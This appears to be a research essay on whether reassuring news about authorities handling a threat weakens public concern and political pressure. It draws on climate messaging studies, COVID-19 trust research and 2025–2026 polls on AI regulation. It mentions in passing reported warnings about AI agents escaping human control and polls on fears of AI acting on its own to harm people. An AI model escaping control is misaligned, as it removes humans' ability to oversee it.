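Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, tested how people respond to news of progress in cutting carbon emissions. Global emissions had stopped growing in 2014 for the first time in 40 years, and some campaigners hoped that reports of progress would encourage people who were tired of gloomy messages. The study gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about this progress. Compared with those who read the pessimistic message, those who read the optimistic one saw climate change as less of a risk to themselves, felt less distress and were less motivated to help reduce emissions.

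The reported contrast is between optimistic and pessimistic news, so good news may have made people complacent, bad news may have spurred them on, or both. The contrast also doesn't show whether people minimised the risk or delegated responsibility for it to leaders. In either case, feeling less at risk would be reasonable if emissions really had come under control.

Marijn Meijers and Bastiaan Rutjens studied faith in science, which is closer to delegating the problem to others. Drawing on compensatory control theory, they proposed that scientific progress can make the world seem orderly, much as God or the government can. If people believe scientists are managing climate change, they may feel less need to restore order by acting themselves. An early version of the experiments appears in Rutjens's doctoral thesis, *Start making sense* (2012).

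In one experiment, 41 Dutch students read one of two invented news articles. One article said science was rapidly advancing towards solving problems such as cancer and climate change, and the other said it was advancing too slowly. Students who read the article about rapid progress agreed less with statements in favour of sustainable living (5.15 against 5.95 on a 7-point scale, a *d* of about 1.0). They also picked fewer organic products in an imaginary shopping trip (1.95 against 3.10 out of six), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

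In another experiment, 84 students imagined running a polluting factory and decided how often to switch on its costly filters. Those who had read the confident article ran the filters 70% of the time, compared with 83% for those who had read the doubtful one. The difference disappeared among students who had first recalled an event they fully controlled. Rutjens takes this as a sign that feeling in control can replace the need to act.

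These results deserve caution. An effect of a full standard deviation from one short article is implausibly large, and the small sample probably exaggerated it. The task of recalling a controllable event also closely resembles the one that failed to change participants' sense of control in the large replication of the experiment on God. None of the experiments in the thesis included students who read a neutral article, so the thesis results fit two titles equally well: that of the thesis chapter, *Questioning science fosters sustainable behavior*, and that of the journal article, *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour* (2014).

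### When a small measure displaces a large one

People may also relax because they think they have done enough themselves. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan had a popular campaign to save electricity. The political scientist Seth Werfel later surveyed thousands of Japanese people and asked some of them to tick off what they had done to save electricity. Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions* reports that people who completed the checklist were about 13% less likely than the others to support a higher carbon tax. They also ranked energy and the environment lower among national priorities. Werfel's paper, *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), proposes that household actions make people feel that progress is sufficient.

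Later research found a smaller effect. In *Moderating spillover*, Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021) gave a similar checklist to Americans in two experiments with 3,182 and 1,599 participants. The checklist slightly lowered support for a carbon tax described as a cost to individuals in the larger experiment (*d* = 0.16), but not reliably in the smaller one (*d* = 0.09). It made no detectable difference to support when the tax was described as a cost to industry.

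People gave fairness as their reason. Those who had completed the checklist were more inclined to agree that raising the cost of carbon emissions was unfair to them because they already did a lot. Hardly any of them thought their own efforts made government action unnecessary. In the smaller experiment, Sparkman and colleagues also asked some people to connect their green habits with their values and identity, which raised support for the tax. About 57% of that group supported it, compared with 45% of those who only completed the checklist and 50% of those who did neither.

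This is a poor model for confidence in authorities, because people who feel that they have done their share are not trusting anyone else to solve the problem. American experiments on "nudges", mild policies that steer people without forcing them, are a better model. The nudge in one experiment signed households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. When the only alternative was to do nothing, 70% of participants supported a carbon tax. Only 55% did when they could also choose the nudge, even though they were free to choose both. In a later experiment, a nudge about retirement savings did not reduce support for the tax, so people were not just reluctant to adopt two policies at once.

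Participants in several of these experiments wrongly thought the nudge would work about as well as the tax. Support for the tax was 72% among people who were told how little the nudge would achieve, compared with 60% among people who considered the nudge without this explanation. Pointing out that the tax revenue could be used to cut other taxes worked equally well. These results suggest that people overrated the nudge partly by mistake and partly because they wanted to avoid the expense of the tax. Neither reason requires a wish to think well of the government.

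Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) cite these experiments in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, but did not find the same effect in their own. They asked 303 Iranians, 308 Australian students and about 620 other Australians to rate lists of climate measures. Some people rated mostly or only lifestyle changes, and others mostly or only government policies. The type of list made no reliable difference to people's support for government policies or to how responsible they held the government. The researchers had preregistered the experiment with the largest sample.

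Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the countries or tasks in earlier studies. Their participants also never had to choose between a cheap measure and an expensive one, which may matter. A small measure seems most likely to reduce support for a large one when people see the small one as a substitute, overestimate its effect and expect to pay for the large one themselves.

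AI policy can easily meet the first two of these conditions. If people hear that AI companies have made voluntary safety commitments while a legislature is considering binding rules, they may take the commitments as a reason not to support the rules. Explaining what the commitments leave out should restore that support, as it did for the carbon tax. The third condition is less likely to hold, because AI companies would bear most of the direct cost of safety rules, and the checklist made no difference to support for a tax on industry.

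### Private effort and political pressure

Buying organic pasta is a private effort, while signing a petition or voting for a carbon tax puts pressure on others to act. Such pressure matters much more for AI. People can stay at home in a pandemic or fly less to limit global warming, but almost nothing they do in their own households makes an advanced AI system safer. They can instead press governments and companies to act. The Dutch experiments on faith in science mostly concern personal habits and an imaginary factory, so they provide little evidence about AI.

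The evidence on political pressure is mixed, and most of it is about reminding people of what they do themselves:

- Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes an experiment with 1,846 owners of smallholdings in New Zealand. Those who read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste became less supportive of climate policy for farming.
- Stanford's *Why common climate messaging often backfires* (2025) reports that campaigns about personal behaviour alone can make people less willing to vote or protest over the climate.
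- Institute for Public Relations' *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior* summarises three American surveys with nearly 6,000 people in total. Reminders of past actions made people feel that they had done more of their share, but no less willing to act collectively.
- Lacasse (2017), in *Can't Hurt, Might Help*, asked some of 125 volunteers to take up a green habit for three weeks. They became more likely than the others to contact their senator about climate change, although their support for policies to cut emissions hardly changed.

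The American surveys are especially useful because they measure the feeling of having done enough separately from the willingness to do more. People can have the feeling and still take part in politics. In *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, Raimi (2021) therefore advises campaigners to present small actions as steps towards a larger goal. This fits the finding that support for a carbon tax rose when people thought about their values.

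Only the German panel measured how political intentions changed around real news of leaders acting. The share of Germans who wanted to act politically fell by four percentage points during the Paris summit and had risen by three points a month later. If reassuring news does weaken political pressure, the effect may last only a few weeks. That could still matter if a vote on a law takes place during that time.

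### Would AI summits have the same effect?

Governments have held international summits on AI since November 2023, when the first took place at Bletchley Park in England. As at climate summits, leaders meet publicly to discuss a danger that few citizens understand. But the Bletchley meeting produced a declaration of shared concern without national pledges like those in the Paris Agreement, and German confidence rose mainly after an agreement was reached. A summit that ends in a declaration may do more to raise awareness of AI's dangers than to convince people that anyone has AI under control. In Lima, good and bad news about the climate talks both raised awareness.

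Finding out would take a larger study than the one in Germany. Suppose an AI summit lowered the share of people who want their government to take the lead by as much as in the German panel, from 61% to 56%. With separate samples before and after the summit, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. To compare that change with the one in a country where the summit got little coverage, they would need about 3,000 people in each of four surveys, although interviewing the same people twice would reduce the number. If the summit led people to delegate, their estimates of how dangerous AI would be if unmanaged would stay the same, their confidence in governments would rise, and those who became more confident would become less likely to write to their representatives.

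## What did the COVID-19 pandemic show about trust in authorities?

In early 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic suddenly made people all over the world depend on their governments for protection from a danger that few of them understood. If dependence and confusion increase trust, as system justification theory and Shepherd and Kay's experiments suggest, trust should have risen. It did in many countries, at least for a while, but people also had more ordinary reasons to approve of their governments.

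### Did the threat raise trust?

In political science, a rally effect is a rise in support for leaders and institutions at the start of a crisis. Sibley and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of the COVID-19 pandemic and nationwide lockdown on trust*, found one in New Zealand. They compared 1,003 people who had answered a survey before the country's lockdown with 1,003 similar people who answered it during the first 18 days. Those surveyed during lockdown trusted the government more and were more satisfied with it.

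*Political attitude change over time following COVID-19 lockdown* (Satherley, Zubielevitch and colleagues, 2022) analysed about 42,000 responses to a national survey to see how long this lasted. The study estimated how much attitudes jumped on 23 March 2020, when Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern announced the lockdown, and followed them for five months. Satisfaction with the government jumped by 1.14 points on a 0-to-10 scale, about 0.4 standard deviations. The table compares supporters of Labour, the main governing party, with supporters of National, the main opposition party.

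| Attitude | Immediate rise | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Labour voters' satisfaction with the government (0–10) | 0.70 | At least 5 months |
| National voters' satisfaction with the government (0–10) | 1.73 | About 60 days |
| National voters' support for Labour (1–7) | 0.33 | About 29 days |
| Everyone's trust in politicians (1–7) | 0.44 | At least 5 months |

Opposition voters rallied more strongly, probably because they had been less satisfied before, but their satisfaction returned to its old level within about two months. The overall rise in New Zealand was fairly durable compared with rallies after terrorist attacks, which lasted between 8 and 20 weeks in research that Satherley and colleagues cite. The country's success against the virus may have helped sustain it.

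The survey compared different people who answered on different days. From 4 April the researchers also advertised on Facebook, which brought in about 6,000 new or returning participants. People who answered after the lockdown may therefore have differed from those who answered before it, but this is unlikely to explain a jump that began in March.

The rally extended beyond New Zealand. In *The effect of COVID‐19 lockdowns on political support*, Bol, Giani and colleagues (2021) used surveys that were already under way in several western European countries when lockdowns began. People who answered after the lockdown were more inclined to vote for the governing party, trusted the government more and were more satisfied with democracy than those who answered before it. Blais, Bol and colleagues (2020) suggested in *Covid-19 lockdowns*, an article on these results, that people understood the need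 for strict measures and rewarded the governments that took them.

Using a Dutch household survey from March 2020, Schraff (2021), in *Political trust during the Covid-19 pandemic*, instead attributed the rise in trust to the growing number of cases, not the lockdown. He argued that shared anxiety had weakened people's usual judgements of institutions and led them to cling to those institutions for security.

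Cases and lockdowns came within weeks of each other, so surveys can hardly separate their effects. The New Zealand results suggest that the lockdown explains the rise in satisfaction better, because satisfaction jumped around the announcement, while cases build up over days and weeks. But a steep enough trend can look like a jump in a statistical model, and people also learned from the announcement how serious the danger was.

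### Were people defending the system or judging its work?

Schraff's lifebuoy explanation resembles compensatory control theory, in which frightened people get a sense of control from the authorities. Blais and colleagues' explanation doesn't require that motive, because people who want protection have good reason to approve of a government that provides it. If approval depends on results, trust should fall when the authorities do badly, even though the threat is then greatest.

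*Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19* reports that 27.7% of people in England had a fair amount or a great deal of trust in the government to control the virus around New Year 2021, when cases after the first wave were at their highest. By the second half of March, when cases were at their lowest, 44.0% did.

Comparisons between countries suggest the same thing. *Trust in Government Actions During the COVID-19 Crisis* examines two surveys. In both, Vietnam, which had very few infections, had the most trusted government, and governments that the media had criticised heavily ranked near the bottom. In the 19 countries covered by *COVID-SCORE*, people rated their government's response lower where there were more cases per million (a correlation of −0.36), but with so few countries, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

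There is also direct evidence against the idea that threat alone raises trust. *Social and political trust diverge during a crisis* describes an experiment in four European countries in which messages about COVID-19 lowered people's trust in politics and in each other, although the results varied with the topic of the message. In another study, people who had been in contact with someone showing symptoms were less trusting. *The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity* reports the longer-run finding stated in its title.

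In New Zealand, satisfaction with the economy rose by 0.38 points on the 0–10 scale around the day the government announced that most of the economy would close, and satisfaction with social conditions rose by 0.29 points. People who approved of the decision to fight the virus had no obvious reason to think better of the economy. A general wish to see the country as sound would explain the rise, but so would good feeling about the government that affected people's other answers. The effect was small and soon disappeared. Among National voters, satisfaction with the economy fell from 5.27 just before the announcement to 4.05 about two months after it.

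Few studies measured system justification itself. One that did, *Exploring Higher Education Pathways for Coping With the Threat of COVID-19*, asked students how much they justified the university system. Those who felt that the pandemic threatened their academic progress justified it less, the opposite of what one would expect if threat makes people defend the system. Students who justified the system more also felt less helpless and saw their new learning conditions as less threatening. These are correlations, so students whose universities handled remote teaching well may have had both a better opinion of the system and less reason to feel helpless.

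The motive is also difficult to measure during a crisis. *Between Conspiracy Beliefs, Ingroup Bias, and System Justification* adapted the usual eight statements to the pandemic, including "I find our society fair when combating the coronavirus". A person might agree with this because they want to believe it or because their society is being fair, and the scale cannot distinguish between these reasons.

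The best evidence for a motive is that trust seems to have comforted people, which is the link missing from Shepherd and Kay's chain. Roccato, Colloca and colleagues (2021), in *Coping with the COVID‐19 pandemic through institutional trust*, surveyed 1,070 Italians three times and found that those whose trust in institutions had increased were afterwards less anxious. This does not show that people trusted institutions *because* it was comforting. Trust can also reduce anxiety when it is based on good reasons, as when a patient comes to trust a good surgeon.

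The rally effect is well established in several countries, but people's approval of what their governments were doing explains most of it at least as well as system justification does. System justification may have added to the effect in the first few weeks, before anyone had results to judge.

### Did trust make people less alarmed?

People who trust the authorities to control a virus might worry less about it. In *Risk perceptions of COVID-19 around the world*, Dryhurst, Schneider and colleagues (2020) tested this with 6,991 people in ten countries between mid-March and mid-April 2020. They combined questions about worry, the likelihood of infection and the seriousness of the disease into one measure of perceived risk. They also measured institutional confidence directly, by asking how much people trusted their country's politicians to deal effectively with the pandemic.

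The table shows how each belief is related to perceived risk in all ten countries combined. Each figure is the difference in perceived risk, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the belief, holding people's other answers constant.

| Belief | Link with perceived risk | Countries with a reliable link |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in politicians to handle the pandemic | −0.06 | 2 of 10 |
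| Belief that the country's actions make a difference | −0.15 | 5 of 10 |
| Trust in scientists | 0.08 | 0 of 10 |
| Trust in doctors and nurses | 0.09 | 2 of 10 |

Trust in politicians was associated with slightly less alarm, but the link was reliable only in Spain and South Korea (−0.21 in each) and was zero in the United States. Trust in scientists and medical staff was associated with slightly more alarm, presumably because they were warning people about the virus. Whether trust calms people therefore seems to depend partly on whom they trust and what those people say.

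People who thought their country's measures were working were hardly any less alarmed than other people. Dryhurst and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in perceived risk each belief accounted for by multiplying its adjusted link with perceived risk by its raw correlation. The result for belief in the country's measures was 0.41%, so the raw correlation must have been about −0.03. The link became noticeable only after the researchers allowed for other differences, such as how much people cared about helping others.

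Even in Spain and South Korea, the link between trust and lower perceived risk does not necessarily mean that trust misled people. Most of the questions were about the risk people expected to face with the government's measures in place. People who expected those measures to work would reasonably give a lower estimate, and would be mistaken only if they overrated them. None of the questions on perceived risk were about how bad the pandemic would be without government action, so the answers cannot distinguish people who relied on the government to handle a serious threat from people who played down the threat itself.

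In an interview for *Lockdown through a Chinese lens*, one person of Chinese background in New Zealand said, "We trust the government, so we weren't too worried at the time". The speaker expected the government to get the virus under control, but did not say the virus was harmless.

In Singapore, the best-known case, the government tried to keep the public concerned about the virus. Wong and Jensen (2020), in *The paradox of trust: perceived risk and public compliance*, call this approach "defensive pessimism". According to IPUR, a research institute at the National University of Singapore, officials wanted people to be ready for later restrictions. Wong and Jensen followed social media and held online focus groups from January to April 2020, and found that people still saw the risk as low and often did not follow official advice.

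Wong and Jensen propose that people who see a government as competent, caring and open may underestimate the danger and see less need to act themselves. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs, participants gave the government's openness as a reason for feeling at low risk. If so, the warnings reassured people because they came from an authority that seemed to have the situation under control. A company's frank reports about the dangers of its AI models might reassure some readers in the same way.

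*Exploring the Singapore general population's trust in COVID-19 information from different sources* reports a survey in which 85.4% of respondents had high trust in the government's ability to handle the pandemic. But focus groups and social media posts cannot establish how common the reasoning was, or that trust caused it. People in Singapore may also have felt safe in the first weeks because few people around them were ill.

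### Did trust do harm?

Countries where people trusted the government more had lower COVID-19 infection rates, and the association was stronger for trust in other people. This is the opposite of what we would expect if trust made people careless. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared estimated infection rates in 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021, after adjusting for conditions such as climate, altitude, income and population density.

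Bollyky and colleagues estimated that if every country had had at least as much trust in government as Denmark, there would have been 12.9% fewer infections worldwide. With at least as much trust in other people as Denmark, there would have been 40.3% fewer. Both estimates assume that trust caused the differences in infections. In middle-income and high-income countries with better access to vaccines, both kinds of trust were also associated with more vaccination.

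These figures depend on the large assumption that trust itself lowered infection rates. Trusting countries also tend to have less corruption and less inequality, and Bollyky and colleagues tested these factors one at a time. Some of the data on trust date from the pandemic itself, so low infection rates may have increased trust in some places. About 61% of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained. National averages also don't show whether the trusting people within a country behaved more carefully.

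Survey data suggest that people who trusted the authorities more were also more willing to follow COVID-19 guidelines. In Satherley and colleagues' 2021 survey, willingness to follow all of the health ministry's guidelines correlated with satisfaction with the government (0.39) and trust in politicians (0.30). Trust in science mattered more once the researchers accounted for the other attitudes. However, the survey measured stated willingness rather than behavior, and only 8.1% of respondents were unsure or unwilling.

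A rough calculation suggests why complacency did not outweigh this willingness. In Dryhurst and colleagues' data, the correlation between perceived risk and protective behaviour, such as wearing a mask, was 0.28. If trust in politicians lowered perceived risk by 0.06 standard deviations, and the whole correlation was causal, trust would have reduced protective behaviour by 0.06 × 0.28, or about 0.02 standard deviations. Even in Spain and South Korea, the reduction would have been less than 0.1. Both reductions are much smaller than the links with compliance in New Zealand, although the studies measured different things in different places.

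A Chinese study found that trust in the government and experts weakened the link between how dangerous people thought the virus was and how much they complied with policy. *Risk-driven or authority-based?* interprets this as trust undermining compliance. But the same pattern would appear if people who trusted the authorities followed the rules whether or not they were frightened, which would help a government control an epidemic.

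Before the pandemic, experts had scored countries on how well prepared they were, using measures such as the Global Health Security Index. Bollyky and colleagues found that neither these scores nor measures of health-care capacity were associated with lower infection rates. Whether a country had a plan and a responsible agency was therefore a poor guide to how well it would control the virus.

### Official reassurance in early 2020

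Trust helps people follow instructions, so its value depends on whether the instructions are good. For much of January and February 2020, people outside Asia heard little that called for action. When the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention announced the first American case on 21 January, it said the risk to the American public was low for the time being. This assessment covered only the present, like Hubinger's low rating of the risk from current AI models, but a listener could easily have taken it as a forecast.

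Other warnings were public by then or soon afterwards. The health news site STAT was covering the unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 4 January, according to the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. On 24 February, an article in the New York Times warned that the virus seemed to spread through the air like influenza and that people without symptoms could pass it on. CIDRAP (2020), an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reprinted the warning the next day.

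Jacob Falkovich, a blogger in the rationalist community, which studies how to reason better, thought most people had enough information but were waiting for someone's approval to act on it. In *Seeing the Smoke* (Falkovich, 2020), posted on the forum LessWrong on 28 February, he wrote that the worst thing that could happen to readers was to be seen preparing "before you're given permission to", and then gave them permission. The title refers to an experiment in which people stayed in a room filling with smoke because others seemed unconcerned.

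Falkovich mocked journalists who compared the new virus with seasonal flu. He wrote that cases outside China were doubling about every five days and that people are bad at imagining such growth. Six doublings in a month multiply cases by 64, so a low count is a poor guide to the count a month or two later. He accused Vox of making fun of worried people in Silicon Valley on 13 February, and said that most elected officials in the US still seemed unaware of the problem a week later.

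Falkovich explained the delay mainly by conformity, meaning that people followed those around them rather than relying on the government. He also complained that people "keep waiting for the government to do something", but he had no survey or experiment to show whether conformity or trust in authorities was the more common reason. The two can also reinforce each other, since neighbours who trust the government will look calm and others may copy them.

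Some writers at the time encouraged people to defer to experts. A New York Times opinion article by the psychologist David DeSteno argued that people without medical knowledge would let their feelings fill the gaps, and should trust the experts instead of trying to think more carefully. DirectedEvolution, a LessWrong user who later reviewed Falkovich's essay, objected that newspapers were quoting experts who contradicted one another, so readers could not tell which to trust. People face the same difficulty in deciding which experts to trust about AI.

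### Were the early worriers right for good reasons?

Falkovich was right that a disastrous pandemic was coming, but so were people who panic at every outbreak, so his being right doesn't show that his argument was good. Commenters under his essay asked how this virus differed from SARS, bird flu and swine flu, none of which had caused a disaster on the scale he feared. One pointed out that early estimates of the death rate from swine flu in 2009 had been much too high. Falkovich had not answered this objection in his essay. He had explained why early case numbers were not reassuring, but not why cases would keep growing.

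COVID-19 was harder to contain than SARS because people could spread it before falling ill. Health workers can isolate people with symptoms, but they cannot easily find people who are infectious and not yet ill. The New York Times article had made this point four days before Falkovich's essay appeared on LessWrong.

Someone who thought the virus would probably fizzle out could still have good reason to prepare. One commenter noted that Metaculus, a forecasting site, gave the virus a 19% chance of spreading to billions of people. Falkovich put the cost of a month's dry food and disinfectant wipes at $100. At those odds, buying them was worthwhile if they would be worth more than about $530 to a household in a pandemic. The threshold was lower if the household would eat the food anyway.

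Falkovich was also less far ahead of the authorities and the press than the essay implies. DirectedEvolution searched the New York Times for February and found 108 articles mentioning the virus between the 23rd and the 27th, many of which acknowledged that a pandemic was coming. He concluded that the essay was roughly in step with that week's coverage and mattered more as a message to its own community. Falkovich did better as an investor, selling a tenth of his shares on 17 February, before most of the fall in the stock market. The review partly supports his argument, because it shows that many people had not yet prepared even though the warnings were in a leading newspaper.

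The episode also doesn't show that distrust is a better guide than trust. One sceptical commenter predicted that most of the harm would come from people overreacting, and that the trouble would pass after a few bad months. Another, who relied entirely on the health system, thought that anyone in a country with free universal health care had "very little reason to worry", and also turned out to be badly wrong. Slate Star Codex's *Coronavirus* (2020), a blog post of 2 March, was more careful. It recommended Falkovich's essay to readers who wondered why they should prepare, but asked them not to let the post overrule the advice of government agencies.

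### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Another commenter under Falkovich's essay called the virus "partly a test run" for a danger to the whole of humanity, and imagined facing similar odds of a dangerously fast advance in AI a few months before it happened. The pandemic showed that many people can ignore a public warning for weeks and then change their behaviour very quickly. But the virus also corrected misplaced confidence in a way that AI may not. In England, trust was lowest when cases were highest. Infections and deaths gave people a regular measure of how well their government was doing, but nobody publishes a similar measure of how close an AI system is to escaping human control.

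The larger difference is what the authorities need from the public. In a pandemic, they ask millions of people to stay at home, wear masks and get vaccinated, so trust can save lives by making people more willing to comply. Wong and Jensen argue that trust can also do harm in a pandemic, because ordinary people have to manage much of the risk themselves and those who feel too safe may not take precautions. AI policy requires little from the public beyond political attention. Trust therefore cannot make AI safer through compliance, the way it may have reduced infections, and misplaced trust would do harm mainly by weakening the pressure on companies and governments to act.

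## Do people believe that AI risk is under control?

Polls suggest that most Americans do not believe AI risk is under control. Majorities distrust both the government and AI companies on AI, which counts against the simple claim that people who hear of AI risk assume an authority is managing it. The claim has more support in some other countries. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 25 countries in 2025, and in at least half of them most people trusted their own country to regulate AI.

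Nearly all these polls ask about AI in general, which covers jobs and privacy as well as AI risk. Someone may doubt that the government will protect jobs and still think it would stop a dangerous AI system, or the reverse.

### How many Americans trust the government or the companies?

In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 American adults how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Of these, 67% had little or none, up from 62% in 2024 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In May, CBS News (2026) asked adults whether the government would ensure the appropriate use of AI, and 6% said it certainly would, 26% that it probably would, 47% that it probably would not and 20% that it certainly would not. A Fox News poll found that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, about the same share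 as in its polls since 2023.

Trust in companies is little better. In Pew's survey, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Trust was lowest in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 24% had some or a lot. These questions cover different groups, since most businesses that use AI don't build it. In the CBS poll, 78% thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, but 71% also thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances.

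One poll found more trust in companies than the others did. Fathom (2025), an organisation interested in new ways of governing AI, interviewed 2,036 Americans in August and September 2025. Only 35% trusted the federal government to govern AI well, but 50% trusted tech companies and 56% trusted independent experts. Respondents may have taken "tech companies" to mean whoever made their phone rather than the few firms that build the most powerful models.

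Public attention to AI risk rose in September 2026, after warnings about AI agents escaping control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In the Quinnipiac poll, published on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research centre NORC ran from 24 to 28 September. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Yet 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and about 4 in 10 trusted neither main party on it. Most Americans seem to think that controlling AI is the government's job, and to doubt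 that the government is doing it well.

Opinion may have changed less than the news did. Quinnipiac found almost no change since March in the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In February, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and in September, 64% told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast. The figures are only roughly comparable, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure.

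### Could most people still trust somebody?

A person needs to trust only one authority to believe that someone is handling AI risk, and the people who distrust the government may not be the same people who distrust companies. If 67% lack confidence in the government and 59% lack confidence in companies, then between 26% (67 + 59 − 100) and 59% lack confidence in both. The remaining 41% to 74% have confidence in at least one or didn't give a clear opinion.

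Some people who trust neither may trust independent experts, as most people in Fathom's poll did. Others may have no particular body in mind. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 American voters wanted a careful approach to AI, but that voters agreed little on who should regulate it.

The polls show that most Americans do not trust the government with AI, and that most do not trust the companies. Pollsters seem never to have asked whether *somebody* competent is dealing with the danger, so we don't know whether most Americans think so.

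### Do people think present safeguards are enough?

Few Americans think so. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that 15% thought the government was doing enough to regulate AI and 69% thought it was not. By March 2026, the share who thought it was not doing enough had grown to 74%, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 65% said the government had done too little, as did majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

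Even the 15% probably includes some people who don't trust the government much. Someone who thinks AI is harmless could say the government is doing enough because nothing needs doing, which is minimising the risk rather than delegating it to the government.

There seems to be no poll on the separate question of whether people think that rules or safety tests already exist. The nearest figures are about what people want. In June 2026, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89% of 1,690 adults wanted AI companies to be required to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems, and 89% wanted independent reviews before release. But people can support a requirement that they assume is already law, as many would if asked whether airlines should have to inspect their planes.

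A better question would be factual, such as whether a company may release a new AI model without passing a government safety test. People who wrongly think their country requires such tests have a reason to feel safe even if they have no wish for comfort. Correcting the mistake would also be a simple way to test motive. People who had only been misinformed should lose confidence, while people who wanted to feel safe might look for another authority to trust.

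### Why are other countries more trusting?

Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) report in *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* that, across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, a median of 55% of adults trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and a median of 32% did not. Trust was highest in India, where 89% had at least some trust and 71% had a lot. About two-thirds or more trusted their country in Indonesia, Israel, Germany, the Netherlands, Australia and South Africa, but only 22% did in Greece. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

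Futurism reports that on the same question, 44% of Americans trusted their country and 47% did not. That level of trust is below the median, but Americans expressed much less trust in Pew's other surveys, in which 62% in 2024 and 67% in 2026 had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. Distrust is unlikely to have fallen by 15 points and then risen by 20 within two years, so the wording probably explains most of the gap, perhaps because people trust their country more than its government.

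In another international survey, the figure for Americans was only 31%, the lowest of the countries covered, according to dev.ua, which cites Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Surveys differ so much that countries can be compared only on answers to the same question.

People's trust also reflects their general opinion of an institution. In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Those who had a favourable view of any of the three were more likely to trust it. System justification, in which people defend a system they depend on, cannot fully explain this. Median trust in the EU was 54% in the nine member countries surveyed and 48% in the others, although people outside the EU don't live under its institutions and have little reason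 to defend them.

In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people about AI. *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (Say, 2025) reports that 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2022. This suggests that many were not comfortable with the situation at the time. It also implies some faith in the authorities, because people are unlikely to be reassured by laws they expect to fail.

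### Trust and the party in power

A Republican president replaced a Democratic one between Pew's 2024 and 2026 surveys. The table shows the share of each party's supporters, including independents who lean towards it, with little or no confidence.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
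| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

By March 2025, two months after the inauguration, Republicans had become more likely than Democrats to have at least some trust in the US to regulate AI (54% versus 36%), according to The Next Web (2026). In most of the countries that Poushter and colleagues studied, supporters of the governing party were also more likely than others to trust their country with AI.

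Much of the apparent confidence in the system may therefore be confidence in whoever is running it. A general wish to see American institutions as sound should not depend so heavily on who won the last election. A year into Trump's second term, Democrats trusted his government with AI far less than they had trusted the previous one, even though Kristin Laurin had found that members of both parties warmed to him within a week of his first inauguration. System justification may still have some effect, but party loyalty clearly has a larger one here.

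Confidence in AI companies moved in the same directions, by 6 or 7 points, even though no election had changed who runs them. Perhaps people had come to associate the companies with the administration. Even among each party's supporters, only about half in the AP-NORC poll thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly 3 in 10 thought neither was.

### Do people expect someone to step in later?

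People who distrust the authorities today may still expect them to act once the danger is obvious, as Aschenbrenner did. When CBS asked Americans about the future, two-thirds answered that the government would not ensure the appropriate use of AI. This is evidence against that expectation, but "appropriate use" suggests everyday problems rather than emergencies. A person might expect the government to do nothing about fake videos and still expect it to shut down an AI system that was attacking power stations.

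The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans about much more capable systems. Half expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, and this was also the most common expectation for superhuman AI. More people thought something would prevent superhuman AI than expert-level AI, but a majority still expected someone to build superhuman AI. The institute's summary combines people who expect the technology to fall short, who are minimising the danger, with people who expect the government to forbid it, who are delegating. We therefore can't tell from the combined figure how common delegating is.

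In the Verasight survey, 80% wanted the federal government to have the power to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk, even though most people don't trust the government to regulate AI. People may think it regulates badly because it lacks such powers, or they may prefer a clumsy regulator to none. Some may also expect it to do better in an emergency, which a pollster could check by asking how likely the government would be to act in time if an AI system became clearly dangerous.

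### Is the worry wide but shallow?

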